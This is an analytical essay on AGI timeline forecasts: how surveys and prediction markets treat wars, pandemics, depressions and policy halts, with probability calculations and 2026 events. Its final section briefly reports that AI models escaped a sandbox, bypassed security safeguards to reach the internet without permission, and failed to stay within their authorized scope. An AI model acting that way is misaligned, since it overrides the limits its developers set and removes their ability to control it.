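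If disruption explained the whole difference, it would have to prevent about two-thirds of the arrivals that would otherwise come by 2033. The average AI researcher would have to believe that something on the scale of a world war was more likely than not to stop the field within ten years, and it would be surprising if researchers believed this without mentioning it. The difference, as a share of the arrivals otherwise expected, should also be larger over twenty years, since a war would have twice as long to break out, but it stays about the same. That fits better with respondents interpreting "every task" and "every occupation" as different questions.

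Grace and colleagues offer several such explanations. Thinking first about the work of a surgeon or a truck driver may make full automation seem more distant. Respondents may imagine physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or they may start to consider whether employers would let machines do a job rather than whether machines could do it. The premise may still account for a small part of the gap.

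So the test rules out the possibility that researchers expect a catastrophe but leave it out of their HLMI dates as instructed. They may follow the instruction and think disruptions fairly unlikely, or they may never think about disruptions at all. In either case, their forecasts are for a world without disruptions. Only respondents who account for disruptions despite the instruction give unconditional answers. The 2042 date is therefore best read as conditional, with some unknown number of unconditional answers mixed in.

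AI Impacts could easily test how much the line about disruption affects HLMI forecasts. It already assigns different wordings of the same question to random groups to see whether the wording matters, so it could leave the line out for half of the HLMI group.

### The expert panel's 80% and 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry figures and experienced forecasters. Its AGI question does not include an instruction to ignore disruptions. As section 1 explained, the forecast year is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, with a median year of 2050 if it happens.

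Section 1 multiplied the two to get a rough overall median of 2057. The general rule is short. Let a be the chance that AGI arrives before the limit, and let F(t) be the conditional curve, meaning the chance that it has arrived by year t if it arrives before the limit at all. The overall chance of AGI by year t is then a × F(t). The overall median is the year in which that product reaches 50%, so

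F(t) = 0.5 / a.

With a = 0.8, the conditional curve has to reach 62.5%, which is halfway between 50% (reached in 2050) and 75% (reached in 2065). The curve flattens, taking eleven years to rise from 25% to 50% and fifteen to rise from 50% to 75%, so it passes 62.5% slightly before the middle of those fifteen years. A smooth curve through the published points gives 2056.

The same division shifts the forecast's early dates much less than its late ones. The overall chance reaches 25% when the conditional curve stands at 31%, around 2042, which is three years later than the panel's 25% date of 2039. It reaches 75% only when the conditional curve stands at 94%, far later than the panel's 75% date of 2065 and beyond anything in the institute's published summary. Someone planning around the early dates can therefore nearly ignore the condition, but someone who wants to know how late AGI might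 arrive has to account for it.

A lower chance of arrival would make the overall median later. If the chance were 60%, the overall median would come when the conditional curve reached 83%, well after 2065. If it were under 50%, there would be no overall median before 2100, even though the headline would still give a year.

Superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. If their curve rises at the same pace as the experts', their overall median is about 2054.

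These sums treat the panel as one person who answered "80%" and "2050". The Forecasting Research Institute reports the median of everyone's probabilities and the median of everyone's years, and the two may come from different people. An invented panel of three shows what can go wrong:

- Expert A gives AGI an 80% chance before 2100 and, if it comes, a median of 2035.
- Expert B gives 95% and 2050.
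- Expert C gives 40% and 2080.

The panel's medians are 80% and 2050, but no expert gave both answers. If each expert's conditional curve climbs 2 points a year after its median, Expert A's overall median is 2041, Expert B's is 2051, and Expert C's overall probability never reaches 50%. The middle result is 2051. Dividing 50% by the panel's 80% gives 62.5%, which a curve with a 2050 median and the same slope reaches in 2056.

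The shortcut works when the people with the highest probabilities also have the earliest dates, because the same person then has the median probability and the median date. It is natural for opinions to line up this way, since both answers depend on how hard someone thinks AGI is. But someone who thinks AGI will come either soon or never could give a low probability and an early date. The institute has the individual answers and could settle whether the shortcut works here by calculating each panelist's overall median before combining them. Until then, the published figures support an estimate about as precise as "the mid-2050s."

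The panel's question also differs from "when will AGI arrive" because it counts only commercially available systems. A government that kept an AGI for its own use, or a company that judged one too dangerous to sell, would delay that date. Neither decision would delay the AI Futures Project's milestones, which depend on what a company has internally.

The majority vote also matters, because panelists were predicting that most of the panel would agree AGI had arrived, which is slightly different from predicting AGI. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the Effective Altruism Forum post announcing the panel, readers of the institute's first report had already missed this distinction on another question. The institute had given 23% as the probability of a scenario of rapid AI progress. After criticism, it reworded the result to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will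 say the state of AI in 2030 most closely matches that scenario. The difference is probably small for AGI before 2100, since opinion has so much time to settle. But the panel's 20% for no AGI by then includes futures in which AGI exists but half the panel won't call it that and, strictly, futures in which there is no panel left to vote.

The AI Impacts premise is almost the opposite of the panel's condition, since it excludes futures in which a war delays AI but doesn't exclude those in which machines never become good enough. Both conversions involve division. If, for illustration, there were a 10% chance that disruption derails HLMI before the middle of the century, the 2023 survey's curve would have to reach 55.6% (50% divided by 90%) for the overall chance to be 50%. The curve reaches 50% in 2047 but climbs slowly after that, reaching 80% only in 2110, because so many researchers put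 HLMI very late. The median would therefore move six years, to about 2053.

### What the platforms' rules cover

Neither of Metaculus's two well-known AGI questions states a premise. They ask when the first system that meets a list of criteria will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". To count as "weakly general AI", a system must pass a moderately difficult Turing test and a test of resolving ambiguous sentences, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn an old Atari game from limited play. To count as the "first general AI system", it must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer a broad set of exam questions, solve interview-level programming problems, and assemble a scale model of a Ferrari with a robot. Metaculus accepts a demonstration or a credible statement from the developers as evidence that a system qualifies.

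A war that closed the laboratories from 2030 to 2040 would make the answer to either question a later year, so forecasters who expect such a war should put more probability on later years. A permanent ban would mean that AGI never arrives, and forecasters can allow for that by placing probability beyond the last date on the scale.

The criteria can delay the date for reasons unrelated to catastrophes. A company could build software that outperforms nearly everyone at nearly all cognitive work, and the question would stay open until a robot could build the model Ferrari. Secrecy can also delay the date, because a system that a government develops and never announces doesn't count. Forecasters should account for these possible delays, so a late date on the harder question is weak evidence that they expect interruptions.

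Yes-or-no markets, such as those in Manifold's ladder, pay the people who bet on "No" if the date passes without AGI, whether the cause was a war, a treaty or an unexpectedly hard problem. Deciding whether AGI has arrived is more subjective on Manifold than on Metaculus, because the market's creator normally makes that decision.

To calculate the average year it shows for its date question, Manifold must assign a year to every outcome, including the one in which AGI never comes. The choice of year can change the average substantially. For example, Metaculus forecasters placed 2.3% of their probability after 2199. If the rest of the forecast averages 2040, counting that share as the year 2200 adds 0.023 × 160, or nearly four years, to the average, while counting it as the year 3000 adds 22 years. The median is the same either way. A reader who can't find out how a site handles "never" should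 therefore use the median or the ladder instead of the average.

### Forecasts that pay out only in some futures

Forecasters may give conditional answers to an unconditional question. Platforms award them points or money when the question resolves, which requires the platform to still exist and someone to resolve the question. A forecaster who cares only about the score has no reason to give weight to futures in which the question can't be resolved.

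Under logarithmic scoring, a standard rule, a forecaster who reports the probability q earns ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. Let a be the chance that AGI arrives by the date and the site scores the question. Let b be the chance that AGI doesn't arrive and the site scores the question. In the remaining futures nobody gets a score, so they contribute nothing to what she expects to earn:

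expected score = a × ln q + b × ln(1 − q).

This is highest at q = a / (a + b), which is the probability of AGI given that the question gets a score.

The forecaster from section 1 gives a 20% chance of a serious interruption before the end of 2032, and a 43% chance of AGI by then overall. Suppose that a quarter of those interruptions, or 5 percentage points, would also end the platform, and that AGI would never arrive by 2032 in those cases. Then a is 43%, b is 52%, and her best report is 43/95, or 45%. If one interruption in twenty ended the platform, her best report would be 43.4%. If every interruption did, only the 80% of cases without an interruption would be left, and she would report 50%, the same as her conditional forecast.

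The size of the effect thus depends on how many derailing events would also shut down the platform, and most would not. A depression, a ban on large training runs or a blockade that cuts off the supply of advanced chips could each delay AGI by years while leaving a website running. Metaculus stayed open through the Covid-19 pandemic. A nuclear war could shut it down, but that is only part of the risk of derailment. For forecasts a decade out, the distortion from lost platforms is probably one percentage point or less, well below the differences caused by question wording.

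The bias can also run in the other direction, because some forecasters think AGI might cause a catastrophe soon after it arrives. If such futures account for 3 of the 43 points, a falls to 40%, b stays at 57%, and the best report is 41%. Betting for money creates a similar bias. A trader who expects AGI to make everyone rich, or to kill everyone, has less use for winnings in the futures where "Yes" pays, and will offer less for "Yes". It is not obvious whether unpaid futures push published AGI probabilities up or down overall.

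Delayed scoring gives forecasters a stronger incentive to misreport than catastrophe does, but only on some kinds of question. A market on AGI before 2030 pays everyone by 2030, whereas a question that asks for the date is scored only when AGI arrives or the question's range of dates ends. A hypothetical panelist who agrees with the Forecasting Research Institute's expert figures would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%. If she cares only about scores she receives by 2050, she does best on a date question by placing her whole forecast before 2050, because she will be scored by then only if AGI has arrived. Her reported median would be 2039, the year by which she honestly gives AGI a 20% chance (half of the 40%), while her honest median is in the mid-2050s.

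Nobody seems to have measured how far forecasters behave this way, but the 2.3% probability placed after 2199 on Metaculus's harder question is evidence against the extreme version. No one forecasting today is likely to collect points for that 2.3%, and placing weight there slightly lowers a forecaster's score in every future where she is around to see it. Some forecasters were therefore answering the question without regard to their score, though some of the 2.3% may come from people who gave little thought to the tail. The incentive to ignore such late dates is weak anyway, because Metaculus rewards forecasters with points and reputation.

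In real-money markets, traders' money is tied up until the market pays out, which is a larger problem than the one about catastrophes. Suppose traders can earn 5% a year elsewhere, and a market on AGI will pay out in four years. A dollar due in four years is then worth about 82 cents today. A trader who believes the chance is exactly 50% will pay at most 41 cents for either side, so she won't trade if "Yes" is priced between 41 and 59 cents. The price can therefore be 9 points away from what every trader believes without anyone correcting it. That is more than the 7 points between the invented forecaster's conditional and unconditional figures, so we can't tell from the price of a long-dated market which of the two its traders had in mind.

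## How likely a war, pandemic or depression is to delay AGI

A forecast that leaves out wars, pandemics and depressions is hard to use without some idea of how likely they are to delay AGI. For each kind of event, the estimate is the yearly chance that it happens multiplied by the chance that it then delays AGI past the date of interest. Most published odds cover only the chance that the event happens.

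They also tend to cover several years at once. If P is the chance over n years, and the risk is the same every year, then

yearly chance = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

A 10% chance over twenty years comes to a little over 0.5% a year, and a 40% chance over ten years comes to 5%.

The chance that a catastrophe delays AGI past a deadline it would otherwise have met depends on the length of the delay and on how close to the deadline AGI would have arrived. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2032, with 10 of those percentage points in 2031 and another 10 in 2032. A war in 2029 that sets the field back two years would push those 20 points past the deadline, so the chance of missing it is 20/50, or 40%. If the war set the field back five years, it would push all the probability she had placed on 2029 through 2032 past the deadline.

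### A forecast with a number for every interruption

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the probability of each interruption separately, so readers can reuse the individual estimates. They forecast the chance that by 2043 AI will do nearly all valuable work, at scale and at human cost or less, which they call transformative AGI. Their first five steps concern technology and production: finding the algorithms (60%), getting AI to learn faster than people do (40%), running it for under $25 an hour (16%), building cheap robots (60%), and making enough chips and electricity (46%). These probabilities multiply to about 1.1%.

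The other five steps are chances of avoiding derailment. Each one supposes that the world is otherwise on course for transformative AGI.

| Possible derailment | Chance of avoiding it by 2043 | Chance of avoiding it by 2100 | Basis of the 2043 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human regulation | 70% | 90% | Judgement |
| Delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 95% | Judgement; early AGIs might slow the work or advise people to |
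| War | 70% | 90% | 40% chance of a severe war × 75% chance that it delays AGI |
| Pandemics | 90% | 95% | 5% chance of delay from a natural pandemic, 5% from an engineered one |
| Severe depression | 95% | 98% | 10% chance of a depression × 50% chance that it delays AGI |
| All five | 38% | 72% | Product of the rows above |

The technical steps alone give a 1.1% chance of AGI, and multiplying that by the 38% chance that nothing derails progress gives the final estimate of 0.4%. The technical steps therefore lower the forecast far more than the interruptions do. A reader who finds the technical steps far too pessimistic can still use the derailment estimates. Counting only war, pandemics and depression, the chance of no derailment is 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95, or 60%, which is equivalent to a 2.5% chance of derailment a year over twenty years.

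The Great Depression is the only recession of the past century in the developed world that is widely regarded as a depression. Applications for US utility patents fell by over 40% during it and didn't return to their earlier peak until the 1960s. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count it as the only depression in US history that slowed technology. One such event in about 200 years gives the yearly rate of 0.5% mentioned in section 1.

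Their guess that only half of such depressions would delay AGI may discount the same thing twice. Their figure of one event in 200 years already counts only depressions that slowed invention, so halving it because some depressions don't slow invention seems to lower the risk too much. Halving makes more sense if it accounts for depressions that arrive after AGI does, or that delay it too briefly to matter.

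They gathered other people's forecasts of war, which implied a 36% to 71% chance of a conflict over Taiwan within fifteen years and a 20% to 45% chance of a great-power war by 2043. They leaned towards lower figures of about 30% and 10%, then raised the combined chance to 40% to allow for rival states attacking as AGI came near.

The 71% at the top of the Taiwan range deserves little weight. In three annual polls, 6%, 11% and 7% of international relations experts predicted that China would use force within a year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders averaged these to 8%, treated that as a yearly probability and compounded it to 71%. But the share of people who expect an event isn't its probability. If every expert had thought the chance was 20%, none of them would have predicted a conflict. The 36% is sounder. It extends a July 2021 forecast in which six superforecasters gave a 14% chance of a conflict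 with at least 100 deaths within five years. Those five years have now passed without one, as a 14% forecast would lead us to expect.

The 18% chance of a 1918-scale pandemic mentioned in section 1 comes from a study of historical epidemics that implies a 1% yearly risk. Putting the chance of delay at 5% assumes that just over a quarter of such pandemics would delay AGI. For engineered pandemics, they found odds of roughly 2% to 6% for the event itself and also put the chance of delay at 5%. That would be far too high if the event odds were right, but they expected AI to make such pathogens easier to design.

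Their list of pandemic forecasts gives a 66.8% chance of a COVID-like pandemic within twenty years, beside a yearly risk of about 2%. This seems to be a mistake. At 2% a year, the chance over twenty years is 33.2%, and 66.8% is the chance that no such pandemic happens. The mistake doesn't affect their result, which uses the rarer 1918-scale event.

### Objections to the long product

Splitting an outcome into enough steps can make it look improbable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this the multiple-stage fallacy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by treating the race as six stages with even odds in each. But a candidate who had already survived five stages would have had better than even odds in the sixth.

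They say in their defence that they estimated each step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded. They also applied the method to 2100 and got 41%. That answers the objection that ten factors must always multiply to almost nothing, but the conditional estimates could still be wrong.

Critics found that the war and depression estimates may not be properly conditioned on the forecast's other steps. The fifth step assumes that the world has built chip factories much faster than it does today. Most of those factories would presumably be outside Taiwan, so a war there would do less damage than it would now, but the war estimate relies heavily on the current concentration of factories in Taiwan. Sanders conceded that the estimated odds of a Taiwan derailment might be too high for this reason. The depression estimate uses a historical rate, which may not suit an economy in which AI already does a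 good part of the work.

Derailments can also overlap. A war over Taiwan could easily set off a depression, and including both in full would count one disaster twice. For closely linked steps, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest keeping the probability of the least likely one and setting the rest to 100%. Doing this for war, pandemics and depression leaves only the 70% chance that war doesn't derail AGI. If instead no future ever contained more than one derailment, the chance of avoiding all three would be 55%. The published 60% lies between these figures, so correlation among the three can't change it by more than 10 points.

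A deeper objection is that the chain only lets a catastrophe lower the probability of AGI. A war might also speed AGI up if governments spent heavily on AI to win it, and no step allows for that. Sanders agreed that counting such cases would give higher estimates. The two-case sum in section 1 can include them in the probability that AGI arrives despite an interruption.

### Current odds of the events

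Of these events, a Chinese attack on Taiwan is forecast most often. Metaculus' *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (2022) collects probabilities of an invasion before 1 January of several different years. In July 2025 the forecasters gave 20% for 2028, 30% for 2030 and 41% for 2035. The figures for 2030 and 2035 were within a percentage point of those from May 2023. Two years without an invasion should have lowered them, so forecasters must have come to think the remaining years more dangerous.

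The near-term odds of an invasion then dropped. Metaculus's figure for 2028 was 15% at one point in the autumn of 2025 and 10% by mid-November. Some of the drop came from there being fewer months left in which an invasion could happen, but at a constant yearly risk, that would have lowered the figure only from 20% to about 17%.

US officials also see a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2028 as increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), because China's anti-corruption campaign has set back its military and Beijing wants to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election. They expect more danger from 2028 if Taiwan's ruling party, which stresses the island's separate identity, wins again. The Estonian think tank ICDS (2026) judged an attack unlikely while purges have left only two men on the commission that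 commands China's armed forces. But it added that Xi Jinping may have removed his top general because the general thought an immediate attack infeasible.

None of these officials and analysts gave a probability, which may be wise given the record of earlier warnings. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* collected dated warnings from officials and scholars. A former US national security adviser warned in 2021 that an invasion could come within two years, and repeated the warning in 2023. An American admiral thought an invasion might become possible as early as 2022. A scholar put the chance of "some sort of use of force" within five years of 2022 at 100%, but seizing a small outlying island would count as a use of force without shutting down any chip factories.

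A blockade could matter as much to AI as an invasion, because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, needs steady supplies of materials and spare parts from abroad. In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a full-scale blockade at 40% before 2030 and 70% before 2035, though only 90 people had contributed, compared with 886 for the invasion question. A blockade could end within weeks, though.

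The available odds for the other events are older. Most come from the list that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compiled in 2022 and 2023, which includes forecasts from a tournament of about thirty superforecasters and specialists. The yearly figures below use the formula above and assume constant risk.

| What the estimate covers | Source and date | Chance | Per year | Event or delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
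| Great-power war by 2043 | Metaculus, October 2022 | 45% | 2.9% | Event |
| World War 3 by 2050 | Metaculus, May 2023 | 23% | 1.0% | Event |
| Nuclear war that kills at least 10% of people by 2050 | Tournament, October 2022 | 2% | 0.07% | Event |
| Invasion of Taiwan before 2028 | Metaculus, November 2025 | 10% | 5% | Event |
| Invasion of Taiwan before 2030 | Manifold, May 2026 | 32% | 10% | Event |
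| Invasion of Taiwan before 2035 | Metaculus, July 2025 | 41% | 5.4% | Event |
| Full-scale blockade of Taiwan before 2035 | Metaculus, November 2025 | 70% | 12% | Event |
| Natural pandemic like that of 1918, within 20 years | Study of past epidemics, 2021 | 18% | 1% | Event |
| Natural pandemic that kills at least 1% of people by 2050 | Tournament, 2022 | 3% | 0.1% | Event |
| Engineered pandemic that kills at least 1% of people by 2050 | Tournament, 2022 | 3% | 0.1% | Event |
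| Severe depression within 20 years | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | 10% | 0.5% | Event |
| War delays AGI past 2042 | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | 30% | 1.8% | Delay |
| Pandemic delays AGI past 2042 | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | 10% | 0.5% | Delay |
| Depression delays AGI past 2042 | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | 5% | 0.3% | Delay |

In the table, Manifold's price for an invasion implies about twice the yearly risk of the Metaculus forecasts, although the Manifold market pays out based on a Metaculus question about the same event. Manifold's traders use play money, and the dates differ by several months, so neither figure is clearly more reliable.

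The estimates for natural pandemics differ by a factor of about nine. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe the forecasts as broadly consistent because the low ones cover only pandemics worse than 1918. But they put the 1918 death toll at about 1% of humanity, the same threshold the tournament used, so the historical study and the forecasters do disagree. A study of past epidemics takes little account of modern vaccines and hospitals, and forecasters tend to find it hard to imagine things they haven't lived through, so the true figure is plausibly somewhere in between.

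### What recent shocks did to AI

No world war or 1918-scale pandemic has struck during the modern AI boom, so estimates of the chance of delay have to rest partly on smaller shocks such as COVID-19. The pandemic closed offices and borders from early 2020, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that it disrupted chip supply chains for years. During that period, OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 and later ChatGPT, and Google's DeepMind made its breakthrough in predicting the shapes of proteins.

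Covid-19 may have delayed AI progress, but any delay was too small to stand out in that record. We can't tell from release dates what researchers would have finished in 2021 with open borders and plentiful chips, and nobody would notice a loss of three or four months. AI research was also unusually easy to continue from home. Chip factories can't be built that way, and a pandemic ten times as deadly would have shut down far more than offices.

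The chip shortage of 2020–22 hurt carmakers badly because they rely on large numbers of cheap, older chips. AI companies bought relatively few chips at high prices and could usually outbid other customers. But AI companies now buy so much of the supply of advanced chips that they would have to absorb most of any shortage of them.

The war in Iran, which the United States launched in February 2026, is a more recent test. Iran's retaliation sent energy prices soaring, according to Thai PBS World's *IMF upgrades global growth forecast but warns of 'split' outlook* (2026). In October, refined oil products still cost 70% to 95% more than before the war. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected the economies of Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar to shrink by about 16% over the year.

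AI investment nevertheless stayed strong enough to offset the energy shock globally, though not in every country. The IMF forecast 3.1% global growth for 2026, slightly more than it had expected in July, largely because of spending on AI infrastructure (*IMF says AI investment propping up global growth*, The Straits Times, 2026). It raised its forecasts for countries that supply AI hardware, such as South Korea and Malaysia, but since April it had cut its forecasts for 47% of economies, including several energy importers outside the AI boom. Global growth would have been 2.5% if countries had not drawn down oil reserves, found other suppliers and cut demand. The IMF's deputy research director said the effect of those measures was fading.

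AGI forecasts didn't move later either. In November 2026, nine months after the war began, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier, for reasons related to AI progress.

A condition of "no major war", read literally, may have failed in February 2026 with no visible effect on AI development. The *AI 2027* supplement also assumed "no significant supply chain disruptions", and a war that closed the Strait of Hormuz, the main route for Gulf oil, looks like one. A forecaster could claim that the condition had lapsed and the forecast no longer counted, even though AI companies were spending more than ever. The condition needs a severity threshold based more on disruption to the inputs to AI (chips, electricity, money and researchers) than on the number of countries at war.

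Small differences in wording already decide real bets on the same conflict. On Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, a contract on a US invasion of Iran pays "Yes" only if American forces launch an offensive to take control of Iranian territory by the end of 2026. Airstrikes and troop deployments aren't enough (Frances 2026, *US Iran Polymarket Odds*). So a trader could still collect on "No" after months of war that pushed oil above $100 a barrel. By mid-October there was a ceasefire, which traders gave only a 42% chance of lasting through November.

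The Iran war is weak evidence about how a war over Taiwan would affect AI. The Gulf supplies energy, which countries can store and buy elsewhere, whereas the newest AI chips come mostly from a few factories that Samsung, Intel or TSMC's plants abroad would need years to replace. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that even a quick and bloodless invasion would probably bring sanctions and stop TSMC's exports. But existing data centres would keep running, so the effect on a forecast depends on its date. If AGI needs only a little more computing power than companies already own, the loss of new chips may come too late to delay it.

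The IMF's figures are also less reassuring than the growth rate suggests. The IMF warned in its report that the "technology tailwind could stop abruptly" if investors lower their expectations of AI profits. When AI spending holds up the world economy, a depression is more likely to begin with a collapse in that spending, or to include one. People kept inventing things during the Great Depression, so using it as a guide may underestimate how much such a depression would delay AGI.

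### Low, middle and high yearly chances

The table below is for AGI by the end of 2032, about six years away. Each cell shows the yearly chance of the event multiplied by the chance that it delays AGI past that date.

| Event | Low | Middle | High | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese attack on or blockade of Taiwan | 2% × 25% = 0.5% | 4% × 50% = 2% | 10% × 75% = 7.5% | Low: about what 47 years without major fighting suggest. Middle: between the superforecasters' 3% a year and Metaculus's 5%. High: Manifold's price, with the delay factor Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used for war |
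| Great-power war that starts elsewhere | 0.1% × 70% = 0.07% | 0.5% × 70% = 0.35% | 1% × 70% = 0.7% | Low: near the tournament's figure for nuclear war. High: the Metaculus figure for World War 3. Middle: half of that, since many such wars would start over Taiwan. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used 70% for a nuclear war |
| Pandemic on the scale of 1918 or worse | 0.2% × 10% = 0.02% | 0.6% × 25% = 0.15% | 1.5% × 33% = 0.5% | Low: tournament figures for natural and engineered pandemics. High: 1% for natural ones plus 0.5% for a laboratory accident with bird flu. Middle: between the two |
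| Severe global depression | 0.5% × 10% = 0.05% | 0.5% × 50% = 0.25% | 1% × 75% = 0.75% | Low and middle: one in 200 years. High: one in the past century, with AI spending likely to collapse too. One critic of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggested the 10% in place of their 50% |
| Any of these | About 0.6% | About 2.7% | About 9% | Sum of the rows, less a little for overlap in the high case |

Many of these inputs are judgements, and the delay factors are the weakest. The 75% for war is in the high column because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders chose it for the case where AGI would otherwise arrive just before their 2043 deadline, so even a short delay would make it miss. The middle total is close to the 2.5% a year implied by their estimates, but this isn't independent confirmation because several of the inputs are theirs.

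Taiwan accounts for nearly three-quarters of the total in the middle column and a larger share in the other two. More research on Taiwan would therefore improve the estimate most, especially on how long a war or blockade would keep new chips from AI companies. Doubling the pandemic risk would add only 0.15 points to the middle total.

The 4% is also an average over the six years. If the US officials are right, the chance should be nearer the low column's figure in 2027 and above the middle column's after Taiwan's 2028 election. The risk would then affect a forecast with a median in 2028 less than the average suggests, because most of that forecast's probability falls before the risk rises.

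The figures don't apply to distant dates. A severe war is more likely by 2100 than by 2043, yet Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance that war prevents transformative AGI at 10% for 2100, down from 30% for 2043, because the field would have decades to recover. Spread evenly, that is about 0.14% a year for the 2100 deadline, compared with 1.8% a year for 2043.

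## How likely a government or industry halt is to delay AGI

Wars and pandemics mostly happen for reasons unrelated to AI, but the people deciding on a halt would be watching AI. A halt is also harder to define. A forecast that assumes "no policy halt" may exclude anything from one company's six-week delay, which would move the date of AGI by a few days, to a treaty lasting decades, which would move it by many years.

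### Four kinds of halt and the delay each would bring

The mildest kind of halt is a pause of a few weeks at one company. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pretraining is the stage that gives a model its basic abilities, and it takes the most time and money.

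Such a pause usually delays AGI by less than its own length. AGI arrives when the first company gets there, so if the leader stops for six weeks and its nearest rival is a month behind, the date moves by about a month at most. If a company further back stops, the date may not move at all. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Some work also continues during a pause. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, Anthropic is still doing smaller research runs, which Amodei expects to make up part of the lost time.

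Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for two weeks in research meant to make later models more capable. This costs less than two weeks per model, because researchers keep using the previous one. If the wait lasts w days and the new model would make research k times as fast as the old one, then

time lost = w × (1 − 1/k).

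A 14-day wait delays progress by a little over two days if k = 1.2 and by seven days if k = 2, so the rule slows progress more when AI is speeding up research more.

An agreed slowdown would cover all the leading companies and could last longer. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time for safety research. By "pacing" he meant giving companies time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to check them, not halting training.

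Competition from China limits how long American companies could slow or stop AI development. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Chinese models are four to eight months behind, but much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from training on the outputs of American models. If US companies stopped, China would therefore need about a year to catch up. The group assumes that the US would speed up again when China threatened to take the lead, so it expects a slowdown in one country to gain "at most a year or so".

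A binding national limit has the same ceiling, unless other countries copy it, but companies couldn't abandon it when a rival pulled ahead. The AI Futures Project proposes four versions for the US:

- a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers
- a rule that 70% of computing power goes to customers and 25% to published safety research, which leaves 5% for making AI more capable
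- a ban on using a model for AI research until nine months after its training ends
- a cap on risk as judged by outside assessors, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month

Amodei's outline of a law is milder. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explained that he would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build its successors, and let an agency extend it. By the formula above, a 90-day wait delays progress by 15 days per model if the new model speeds up research by a fifth, and by 45 days if it doubles the speed. Amodei would also let regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, and nobody can say how long those improvements would take. A national limit could thus become law and delay AGI by only a few weeks.

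An international moratorium could last much longer, since no rival would be catching up. The AI Futures Project thinks international agreements could bring years, and potentially decades, of delay. Its *AI 2040* (2026) describes a scenario in which the United States and China act together and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

In that scenario, the deal delays AGI by about five years, compared with ten for superintelligence. According to the summary in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), the two countries let AI develop slowly and pause in the mid-2030s at systems that outdo top human experts at nearly everything. Those systems would count as AGI under the definition in section 1, and without the deal they would have existed by 2030.

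Other proposals aim even more clearly at what comes after AGI. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposes limiting "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". A limit set above human ability wouldn't delay AGI, though the safeguards that OpenAI wants before each step up in capability might. A company's support for limits on AI may therefore apply to superintelligence and not to AGI.

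A moratorium that collapses also delays AGI by less than the time it lasted. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that computing power would keep accumulating during a halt, so developers who broke the agreement could then race with ten or even a hundred times as much of it. Suppose AGI is 12 months away when a three-year halt begins, and the extra computing power cuts the remaining work to six months. AGI then arrives after 42 months instead of 12, a delay of two and a half years. (*AI 2040* deals with this by having the parties destroy the new data centres if the deal fails.)

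### What happened in 2026

Three of the year's pauses concerned training. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment it was meant to work in. In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models because an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* (2026) adds that OpenAI admitted a competitive disadvantage. The third pause was Anthropic's delay in November.

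OpenAI also shelved the planned October public release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorized scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). That decision is weaker evidence about delay, because the company already had the model and could keep using it in research. The same is true of an earlier case that Amodei described to the Council on Foreign Relations, in which Anthropic held back its first Claude model for about six months because it wasn't sure how safe the model was.

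In July, employees of the leading AI companies called for something larger in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The think tank IFP counted over 1,300 signatories, and an earlier count in The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) included Amodei and several chief scientists. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, but they didn't ask it to begin a slowdown. Critics called them naive about China and pointed out that the companies could stop the work themselves.

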